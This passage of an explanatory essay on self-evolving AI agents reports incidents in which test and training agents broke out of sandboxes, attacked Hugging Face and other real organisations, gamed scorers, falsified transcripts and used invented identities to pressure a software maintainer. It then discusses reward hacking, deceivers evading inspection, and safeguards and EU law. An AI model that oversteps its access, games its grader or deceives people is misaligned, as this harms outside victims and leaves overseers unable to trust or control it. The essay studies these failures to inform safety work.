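- **Heritable persistence.** Do prompts, memories, tools, code or learned behaviour pass to later agents?
- **Variation.** Can the system produce different versions, for example by rewriting or retraining itself?
- **Selection pressures.** Do rewards, test scores, sales or the ability to evade controls favour some versions over others?
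- **Access to the environment.** Can the system reach the world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures?

Rana and Singh give no scale for these properties, so how far a system meets each one is a matter of judgement.

### Four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Some reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

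METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

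Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Within hours they could produce the expected answer to any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They put most of their effort, apparently including the attack itself, into getting around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

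Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

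The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of these actions.

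In the fourth incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 18 questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert.

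| Incident | Stage | Internet access | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Testing | Blocked, but agents got through | Shared notes accumulated |
| Anthropic, from April | Testing | Open by mistake | Nothing that Anthropic reports |
| AISI, July | Testing | Open on purpose | Later agents reused what earlier ones had left |
| OpenAI, September | Training | Blocked, but the agent got through | Training was adjusting the model |

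No agent in these cases rewrote its own model and then did damage. In September the model was changing while it acted, but OpenAI's training procedure made the changes. Training with access to real systems still deserves particular attention because a trick that succeeds in training can become part of the model, whereas a test normally leaves the model unchanged.

### New instances

OpenAI started the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and the message board grew partly because new batches arrived on 10 and 11 July.

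The agent that set up the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task became its designated successor, though the first agent had not created it. METR estimates that the successor gave out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

Agents start other agents in ordinary use. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch a few helpers and divide a job among them. OpenAI replayed some cases of misconduct from its internal use of a model to see whether new safeguards would catch them. The safeguards missed one case, in which the model started a second coding agent in a less restricted mode than the job required. OpenAI judged the case to be low severity.

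A helper of this kind runs on its owner's computers, and the owner can shut it down. Agents have copied themselves to other machines when researchers told them to. But Anthropic found no case in which Claude tried to copy itself out of the test, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their secure environment. Today's systems therefore have this property only in part, and people still decide when most agents start and stop.

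### What later agents inherit

Agents pass information to one another much more readily than they copy themselves. In May, during OpenAI's training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. One agent asked for a missing file, and other agents found the notes and added their own. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity made the store unavailable, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Three days later, agents set up a new message board by a different route.

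The agents used an improvised channel again after the old board was removed. OpenAI had trained its research model while that board existed, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The behaviour may therefore have survived in the model after the notes were gone. The agents may instead have had the same idea again, because the shared store was one of their few tools.

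In AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, which gave the agents a form of memory that nobody had designed.

Whether this counts as self-evolution depends on whether the July message board was part of the system. The board grew out of the agents' experience, outlasted individual runs and had no human author. If it was part of the system, it met Gao and colleagues' three criteria. If each agent was a separate system, the agents only read and wrote messages, and every new agent started from the same model. Treating the board as part of the system seems more useful for safety, because agents that joined on 11 July had access to credentials and techniques that the board's founders had lacked.

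People have firmer control over which models get successors. OpenAI has said that it won't resume training the model from the September incident. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Müller and colleagues would call these a breeder's decisions, but nobody was deciding which notes the agents kept.

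### Variation without self-modification

Irregular's staged test is still the clearest example of an agent replacing its own model. In the four incidents, models differed because their developers trained them differently, and runs of the same model differed because of chance and what each agent found.

METR describes three broad approaches on the message board: replacing the software that agents were supposed to attack, tampering with the logs, and interfering with the grading. Agents posted partial results, and others repeated and extended them. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

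The techniques arguably came closer to being an evolving population than the agents did. They varied, agents copied them, and useful ones spread, so they roughly met Lewontin's three conditions without a person choosing among them. This was a small ecosystem scenario that lasted less than a week. It had little in common with the blind mutation in Tierra because agents chose what to try next and assigned the work. Lo and Zhao's model of agent-directed search describes it better.

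The case also complicates Hendrycks's claim that selection produces selfish agents. An agent that risked its own score for the others was not selfish in the everyday sense. It may still count as selfish by Hendrycks's broader definition, because these agents helped the techniques spread in a way that harmed Hugging Face.

### Rewards that favoured cheating

Reward during training is the best-documented selection pressure. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind its research model and found that various forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate hidden software by observing how it responded to inputs. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

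OpenAI found the same trend in how often agents probed systems outside their task. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed that increase.

Broken tasks make the problem worse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a successful cheat earns one point, graders catch a share d of cheats, and each cheat they catch costs c points. The average reward for cheating is then

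(1 − d) − c × d

An honest attempt at an impossible task earns zero. Cheating therefore has a higher expected reward whenever d, the share of cheats that graders catch, is below 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty divided by the reward. If the penalty is as large as the reward, graders have to catch more than half of all cheats to make honesty the better choice. With the same penalty, if honest attempts succeed half the time, catching more than a quarter is enough. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

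This is still breeding, since people wrote the tasks and the rewards, but they didn't choose the trait that spread. In Avida, programs that stopped copying themselves during a test spread in a similar way, through a criterion someone had set for another purpose.

A correct penalty doesn't always prevent bad behaviour, either. OpenAI says the reward signal in the September run already penalised what the agent did. Perhaps the penalty had made such attempts rarer without eliminating them, or the agent had learned from other tasks that looking for a way around an obstacle often works. OpenAI abandoned the model, which suggests that it did not expect more of the same training to solve the problem.

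### Access to computers, people and machines

The agents in all four incidents reached the live internet, so they clearly met the last of Rana and Singh's properties. Humans had chosen to give them this access only in AISI's test, and even there, as OpenAI points out, nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use it.

The incidents also provide evidence on a question that evolutionary theory had left open, which is how well agents can find gaps in a control deliberately. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them. Sharing made each discovery more valuable. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

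1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

On average only about one agent would get out by itself, but with a message board the other 1,199 could follow.

Agents also went beyond their instructions on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found developer keys to US Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

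TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that OpenAI resumed training its agents on 1 October, this time without an internet connection. The agents now practise in an offline imitation of the web with its own search index and message board. Some risk remains, because a group of agents succeeded when OpenAI asked them to break out of the virtual machines that separate them from the host computers.

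**Acting through people.** AISI's agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. It also sent messages and files to others to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. An agent could also act through people to cause physical harm, for example by giving a forklift driver a dangerous order. The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can be an effective barrier, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

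No agent moved a machine in any of the incidents, but developers are starting to make it easier for agents to control machines. Anthropic has given a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers preview access to its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices.

Robotaxis and factory robots already act in the physical world, but their developers normally choose and distribute the software updates. Their accidents are therefore mainly evidence about the risks of physical action. To learn anything about how those risks combine with the risks of self-change, investigators would need to know whether a machine had altered its own behaviour before an accident and which software version it was running.

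### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many newspapers have called these agents "rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. It found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Claude had been instructed to attack and told that everything it could reach was a simulation.

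OpenAI has some evidence that an agent's set-up strongly affects its behavior. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. These were early experiments by the company whose system was being tested.

Faulty configuration explains the behavior of Anthropic's models better than that of OpenAI's agents, which gained access that people had tried to block rather than access left open by mistake. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts so that the challenge seemed impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

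Anthropic's three models also responded differently to similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. These cases suggest that the model's training matters as well as the configuration, though Anthropic acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

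OpenAI describes the July behaviour as misaligned. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence and stresses that this is her personal opinion.

The agents were trying to finish their tasks, or at least to get credit for them, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had rebelled or had plans of their own. "Configuration failure" can also mislead, because it suggests that configuring things correctly is enough. Large organisations routinely make configuration mistakes, and a safe agent would need to cope with some of them.

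### What incident reports leave out

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Ten of AISI's 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, or about one in 12. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, but they can't be used to compare how safe the two organisations' agents are. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic counted all runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and most of those agents may never have tried.

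The results behind AISI's overall figure also differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35. None of the ten came from the other 44 runs, which used five other models. But the runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

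METR and OpenAI differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already produce the answers. The two accounts also seem to conflict over tampering, though they may describe different records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

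The evidence linking training to the attack comes only from OpenAI's analysis, because the earlier training incidents were outside METR's remit. Cheating increased during training, which is good evidence that something in the training encouraged it, but this doesn't show which tasks were responsible or whether the attack would have happened without them. Researchers could find out by training two copies of a model, one with the rewarded cheats and one without, much as SEABench compared agents with unchanged copies of themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

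METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that nothing important was removed without acknowledgement. The investigators had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say that their need to keep good relations with AI companies affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

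**Unreported cases.** Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its own, about three months after the earliest one. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything, so a register based on victims' reports would have missed both cases. Registers based on public announcements may instead repeat a company's explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, as Anthropic does.

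Companies may also know about incidents long before the public does. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, where they imitated an administrator's account. OpenAI's staff also had early signs of the July attack. On 27 June, they traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test and its improvised message board, but the response team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

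Many cases may have gone unreported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of which had not been public, according to Inc. Russia. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety and argues that the suit singles out one company for a problem all large developers share.

In the same week, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access can include unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. This access could reveal much more about causes than an investigation that begins after an attack. But Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, as Inc. Russia notes, and OpenAI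 can still withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

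## Proposed safeguards and existing rules

Outside inspectors can find out why an agent misbehaved, but usually only after it has acted. Researchers have therefore proposed safeguards that work earlier. Some limit who can copy a system or record what each version inherits. Others make harmful variants less successful or test each change before it takes effect. Engineers have tried parts of these safeguards, but nobody has shown that they work together on a robot that keeps changing itself.

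### Control over copying

Eiben and colleagues propose that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility. Staff there could count the robots, limit how many the facility makes per day and test each new one before release. Because every robot starts as a digital specification, staff could also delete a dangerous design before anyone builds it. In an emergency, they could shut the facility down as a "kill switch" to stop evolution.

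Restricting robot production to one place suits hardware because robots still can't make their own chips, motors and batteries. If they ever found another way to reproduce, people could control the supply of an essential ingredient. Eiben's laboratory already builds its robots in one place, which shows that the arrangement is feasible, but not how well it would hold against robots that had evolved for many generations.

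The kill switch also stops only the production of new robots. If the warehouse company's supplier closed its factory, the 1,000 existing robots could still copy grips from one another. The company would also need to control software, for example by setting the robots to install only files its engineers have signed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that imperfect control favours variants that escape it. But the earlier calculation of how evaders spread showed that imperfect controls can hold if evaders are rare or have to pass two different gates. Complete control is also impossible for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded one can copy it. The demand is more realistic as a rule about future releases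 and about whether agents may copy themselves at all.

Eiben and colleagues expect that people will have to keep revising any controls. A car factory can design its safety checks for a fixed model, but evolving robots may change in ways that get around a check. They compare this to an arms race between species. If robots evolved to stop sharing their operating data, for instance, a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box could partly solve the problem. Ofria's experience with Avida supports their expectation, since he had to revise his test twice before the programs stopped getting past it.

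Eiben and colleagues discuss two further measures and doubt that either is enough. Simulations could forecast where evolution is heading. Like weather forecasts, they could be useful without being exact, but nobody can yet model robots evolving in the real world. Engineers could also give robots safe goals, such as not reproducing outside the facility. Later generations might lose those goals, so staff would have to check every new robot for them. People may also hesitate to use the kill switch if they come to see the robots as a form of life.

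### Records of what each version inherits

Developers often make new versions of a model by training it further, attaching an adapter or merging its parameters with another model's. Rana and Singh agree with Müller and colleagues that such variants should count as genetic material, because they carry traits from one version to the next. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering each version's prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings.

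Suppose a faulty grip has spread to 340 of the 1,000 warehouse robots, and 25 of those have modified it. A search for the original file would find only 315. With a lineage record, engineers could find all 340 and identify the robot that first developed the grip.

Rana and Singh would also tie permission to release an agent to a set of conditions:

- The agent cannot obtain cloud computers by itself.
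- It cannot put itself into service without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that the developer can revoke.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer.
- An independent system logs its riskier uses of tools.
- It passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

The proposal comes from a short letter that presents no data. Rana and Singh call these conditions explicit thresholds, but none includes a number, such as how many shutdown tests an agent must pass. Regulators would have to set these numbers before different inspectors could reliably reach the same verdict.

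Independent logging would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some transcripts. But developers can record only the channels of inheritance they know about, and a lineage record of models and prompts would have missed the message board those agents used to pass on their techniques.

### Making deception costly

Regulators could also try to reshape selection, as Rana and Singh call it, so that variants that deceive people or escape human control leave fewer copies than those that don't.

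Suppose, as an illustration, that some versions of the warehouse software hide near misses. They look safer than they are, so engineers make 1.2 copies of them for every copy of an honest version. Inspectors catch a share d of the deceptive versions in each generation and delete them. The deceptive versions then lose ground if

1.2 × (1 − d) < 1

This holds whenever d is above one sixth, or about 17%. Inspectors could therefore miss most deception and still make it a disadvantage, as long as being caught ends a variant's lineage.

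The result changes if some variants hide deception better than others. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of clumsy deceivers but only 5% of skilled ones, and the two kinds start out equal in number. Inspectors then catch 17.5% of deceivers overall, and deception declines slightly in the first generation. But for every copy an honest version leaves, a clumsy deceiver leaves 0.84 and a skilled one leaves 1.14. After ten generations, the ratio of deceivers to honest versions has nearly doubled, and almost all the deceivers are skilled.

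Inspectors could respond by varying their tests, keeping some secret and watching the robots at work. They would also need to estimate how much deception they miss, for example by planting some deceptive versions and counting how many they catch. Attempts to escape may be easier to penalise than deception because they can leave traces, such as a connection to a forbidden computer. Penalties would not guarantee that escapes are prevented, since the OpenAI agent that got past its network restrictions in September did so even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

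### Checking each update

Instead of controlling a whole population, engineers can check every change that a robot proposes to make to itself. Feng and colleagues would have the robot look for the change with the best expected performance, after subtracting the cost of making it, subject to two limits:

R ≤ ε and C(S) + C(H) ≤ β

R is the risk after the update, and ε (epsilon) is the highest risk that people accept. C(S) and C(H) are the costs of the changes to software and hardware, and the robot's adaptation budget, β (beta), caps their sum. A trigger threshold keeps the robot from changing without good reason. In the warehouse, the threshold might be a drop rate of 2%, with changes allowed only above it.

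A separate verifier would check these limits, and the hardware would also have to stay within a set of safe configurations. Feng and colleagues want a log of every change and a way to restore earlier software and hardware. In safety-critical work, a person would have to authorise changes to the robot's goals, model structure or body. They describe this as a roadmap, and no existing system implements all of it.

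Showing that a robot meets a value of ε is harder than choosing the value. If the company accepts one dangerous failure in 100,000 lifts, it needs about 300,000 lifts without one to be 95% confident that a robot meets this limit, which would take one robot about 300 days. A robot that changes every night can get that many trials only in simulation, so the scheme depends heavily on the simulator.

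Nguyen and colleagues divide the checks into five layers, ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most, so an update that changes too much fails before anyone uses computing time to simulate it.

| Layer | Question | Evidence so far | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Is the change small enough to notice and reverse? | Related limits have kept robots within safe bounds during training | Many small changes add up to a large one |
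| Verification gate | Is the new version safe in a simulator or learned world model? | Robots have transferred many simulated skills to real hardware | The simulator no longer matches the robot or its surroundings |
| Monotonicity | Are all protected safety skills at least as good as before? | None in humanoids, as far as Nguyen and colleagues know | Nobody listed the skill that gets worse |
| Alignment check | Do the robot's goals still match what people want? | Developers use human feedback to train language models | People approve a goal that only looks right |
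| Human envelope | Can people pause changes, undo them and lock critical parts? | Software guardrails can enforce written rules | People notice the problem too late |

The evidence for the trust region includes a Unitree G1 humanoid that learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles. Its training included a control barrier function, a formula that marks a boundary the robot should not cross, and afterward it needed no separate safety filter while moving. This is good evidence that limits can guide learning, but it doesn't show what happens when a robot makes hundreds of changes after delivery.

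For the human envelope, Nguyen and colleagues point to ShieldAgent, a program that turns written policies into rules and checks another agent's actions against them. It caught about nine in ten violations (90.1% recall). It checks actions, but a robot would need something similar for updates. The human envelope is the only layer that still works after the robot has adopted an update.

Nguyen and colleagues add physical protection beneath all five layers for when the checks fail. A system called SafeFall predicts when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling, then moves it to spread the impact and protect its fragile parts. Researchers tested it by using ropes to make a full-sized humanoid fall at 3 metres per second. SafeFall reduces damage to the robot, but that does not necessarily protect a person underneath.

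### One new grip, step by step

Suppose the warehouse supplier has switched to slicker cardboard. The robot has dropped 20 of its last 500 boxes, or 4%, which exceeds the 2% trigger, so it starts to practise at night. It then proposes a new grip that squeezes a 7 kg box slightly harder from both sides and lifts it faster. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Trust region.** The company allows an update to change the gripping force by at most 10%. The new grip uses 80 newtons, 5% more than the old one, so it passes.
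2. **Verification gate.** The grip may fail at most 20 times in 10,000 simulated lifts. It fails six times and passes.
3. **Monotonicity.** The robot must still stop within 40 cm when a person steps in front of it. In the simulator it does.
4. **Alignment check.** An engineer reads the reward that the robot used for practice. It gives points for intact boxes and takes them away for coming close to people, so she approves it.
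5. **Human envelope.** The company installs the grip on one robot first and keeps the old version, and a supervisor can stop the trial.

The error is in the second step. The friction between the gripper and the two sides of the box can hold up a weight of at most

2 × μ × F

where F is the gripping force and μ (mu) measures how well the surfaces grip each other. The simulator still has the value for the old cardboard, 0.6, so it calculates a limit of 96 newtons. The box weighs about 69 newtons, and the fast lift adds 14, for a total of 83. In the simulator the box stays in the gripper.

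The new cardboard's coefficient of friction, μ, is only 0.5, so the real limit is 80 newtons. The robot can hold the box still but drops it when the arm accelerates. Ten million simulated lifts would not have revealed this, because all would have used the same wrong value of μ. A slow trial with a real box would not have revealed it either. The company would have to test the grip at full speed, or measure the friction of the new cardboard and correct the simulator before the robot started practising.

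Nguyen and colleagues suggest shrinking the trust region when the robot's model is uncertain. After someone replaces the gripper, for example, the robot could make only a small correction to its grip and would have to recheck it after a few attempts. As it gained experience with the new gripper, it could make larger changes. This would help in the warehouse only if the robot noticed that the cardboard was different. Otherwise, it could be wrongly confident that the new boxes were like the thousands it had lifted before.

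The third step can also let small losses add up. Stopping distances vary from trial to trial, so the company has to tolerate some apparent loss or it would reject almost every update. Suppose it allows each version a stopping distance 1% longer than the one before. After 100 updates, the permitted distance has grown from 40 cm to 108 cm, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor prevents this.

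The gate also tests one robot at a time. A faster route may be safe for one robot but cause collisions when 50 robots take it through the same crossing. Feng and colleagues therefore also want checks on groups of robots.

### Measuring a robot over its lifetime

A robot can become slower, more forgetful or more dangerous over the years even if it passes every check. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measurements for tracking it from one version to the next.

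- **Adaptation rate** is how quickly the robot recovers after something changes. If it needs Δ updates to get back to within a chosen margin of its earlier performance, the rate is 1/Δ.
- **Transient cost** is the work lost during the recovery. It is the sum of the differences between the earlier performance and the performance at each step.
- **Forgetting rate**, described earlier, is the robot's average loss of skill since its best performance.
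- **Safety-regression rate**, also described earlier, is the share of versions that break the safety limits.

Suppose the robot stacked 960 boxes a day before the cardboard changed and 800 the day after. Nightly updates then raise its daily total to 860, 920 and 950. With a margin of 2%, it has recovered once it stacks 941 boxes a day. It passes that level after three updates, so its adaptation rate is one third. Its transient cost is the total shortfall over the four days, 160 + 100 + 40 + 10, or 310 boxes. If its success with glass has fallen from 98% to 88% and its other nine skills are at their best, its forgetting rate is the average drop across all ten, one percentage point. If three of its last 100 versions broke a safety limit, its safety-regression rate is 3%.

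The measurements show trade-offs that a single test score would hide. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for lifelong learning, robots simply trained on one task after another sometimes learned new tasks better than robots using methods designed for lifelong learning, but they retained less. A robot may also recover slowly because it learns badly or because the change was unusually hard, so researchers would have to test different robots on the same changes.

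The safety-regression rate is informative only if it comes from a separate test or from records of what happened on the warehouse floor. If the company measures it with the same simulator that approved the updates, every version the robot adopted will count as safe and the rate will be zero. It would miss the dropped boxes in the cardboard example.

### European law on machines that change themselves

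The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, already uses the term "self-evolving". It sets health and safety requirements for machinery and replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) notes that the high-risk list also includes machinery with such systems built in.

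Both categories concern safety functions. If the warehouse robot uses a learned network to detect people and stop, an outside body has to assess that network. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot and only the grip evolves, these categories don't cover the grip, even though a bad grip can injure someone by dropping a box. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply. An annex also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct the machine at any time.

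"Self-evolving" may also mean something different in this law than in robotics. The testing company Intertek (2025) describes a reading under which a trained model counts as self-evolving even if it stopped learning before delivery, because its behaviour emerged during training. Most machine-learning components with a safety function would then need the stricter assessment. This reading would protect people from unpredictable models that no longer learn, but it would put them in the same category as robots that keep learning after delivery.

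Baker McKenzie adds that the regulation defines "substantial modification" and obliges those who modify machinery to assess the risks. The definition covers digital changes that affect safety and that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Its application to a robot that modifies itself could be disputed. If a robot injured a worker while using a grip it had taught itself, the manufacturer could argue that it had planned for the robot to learn new grips, and the worker could argue that nobody had planned that particular grip.

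The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A substantial change to such a system requires a new assessment unless the provider specified the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later. The exemption for changes specified in advance suits a robot that adjusts its gripping force within a stated range. It suits open-ended self-evolution much less well, because the provider can't specify changes that nobody has foreseen.

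In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two laws fit together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Omnibus also moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act, so the Act's technical obligations no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The amendment, as quoted by IBF Solutions, requires these to apply by 2 August 2028.

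For up to 18 months after January 2027, outside bodies may have to assess self-evolving safety functions before the new AI requirements exist. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, once the EU has recognised them. How well this works for self-evolving robots will depend on whether those standards specifically cover updates that a machine makes to itself.

### Standards and rules elsewhere

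Manufacturers usually show that a robot is safe by following technical standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these standards assume a robot's behaviour is fixed and certified before delivery. The standards offer no clear way to recertify a robot that keeps changing. Nguyen and colleagues would have each update approved separately, and they suggest turning the standards into limits that software can check.

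It is also unclear who is responsible when a change that an agent made to itself injures someone. An investigator would need a record of what changed and a standard to judge it by, but Nguyen and colleagues find that both are missing. Eiben and colleagues use a philosophical test of meaningful human control, which requires that the system follow human interests and that at least one person understand both how it works and its moral significance. They think their central facility would partly meet the first requirement, but that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second.

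Some rules in the United States and China already subject updates to official review, but only in particular industries. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan". If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it describes without applying again each time. China requires carmakers to file software upgrades with the authorities before sending them to cars on the road. Neither rule covers warehouse robots, and both depend on the company knowing in advance what will change, which would be difficult with a robot that rewrites itself overnight.

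### The case against full autonomy and the case for adaptation

Mitchell and colleagues think no set of safeguards justifies building fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research, products and marketing, and considered how giving up more human control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, grow with autonomy, but so do many risks. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

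Their main reason is that an agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that no developer foresaw. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much the same when they found unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. At lower levels of autonomy, developers choose the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

Mitchell and colleagues also recall that in 1980 American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for independent checks with a person in charge, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, since those computers neither learned nor acted by themselves.

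The review sorts benefits and risks by judgement and doesn't measure how large they are. Its scale also measures control over a program, not how much a system changes itself. A warehouse robot that stores a new grip every night may never write code, so it could rank fairly low and still become different from the machine that inspectors approved. Ordinary programming agents already write and run code, so what the proposed ban covers depends on what counts as a predefined constraint.

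Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help people understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a very general AI should leave people some control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems.

Robotics researchers have a more practical argument for letting robots change themselves. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything a robot will meet in a home or on a road. Nguyen and colleagues add that a robot's body wears out, and that a humanoid depends on so many learned models that engineers can't update them all by hand. A robot that never changes can also become dangerous, for instance if it keeps using its old grip on slick cardboard.

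These arguments show that robots need updates, but not that robots should approve their own. A robot could propose a change and wait for a person to accept it. If each of the 1,000 warehouse robots proposed one change a night and an engineer needed ten minutes to review each, the company would need about 21 engineers working eight-hour shifts. If the company combined the proposals into one update for the whole fleet, a single engineer could spend a full day reviewing it, but any problem she missed would reach every robot.

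Human approval is hardest to arrange where self-changing robots would be most useful. Eiben and colleagues have in mind mines, the seafloor and other planets, where people cannot easily supervise or repair a machine. A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could stop a robot there from making a bad movement. But a robot's slow loop takes hours to months, so even at that distance a person would have time to review a lasting change before the robot adopts it.
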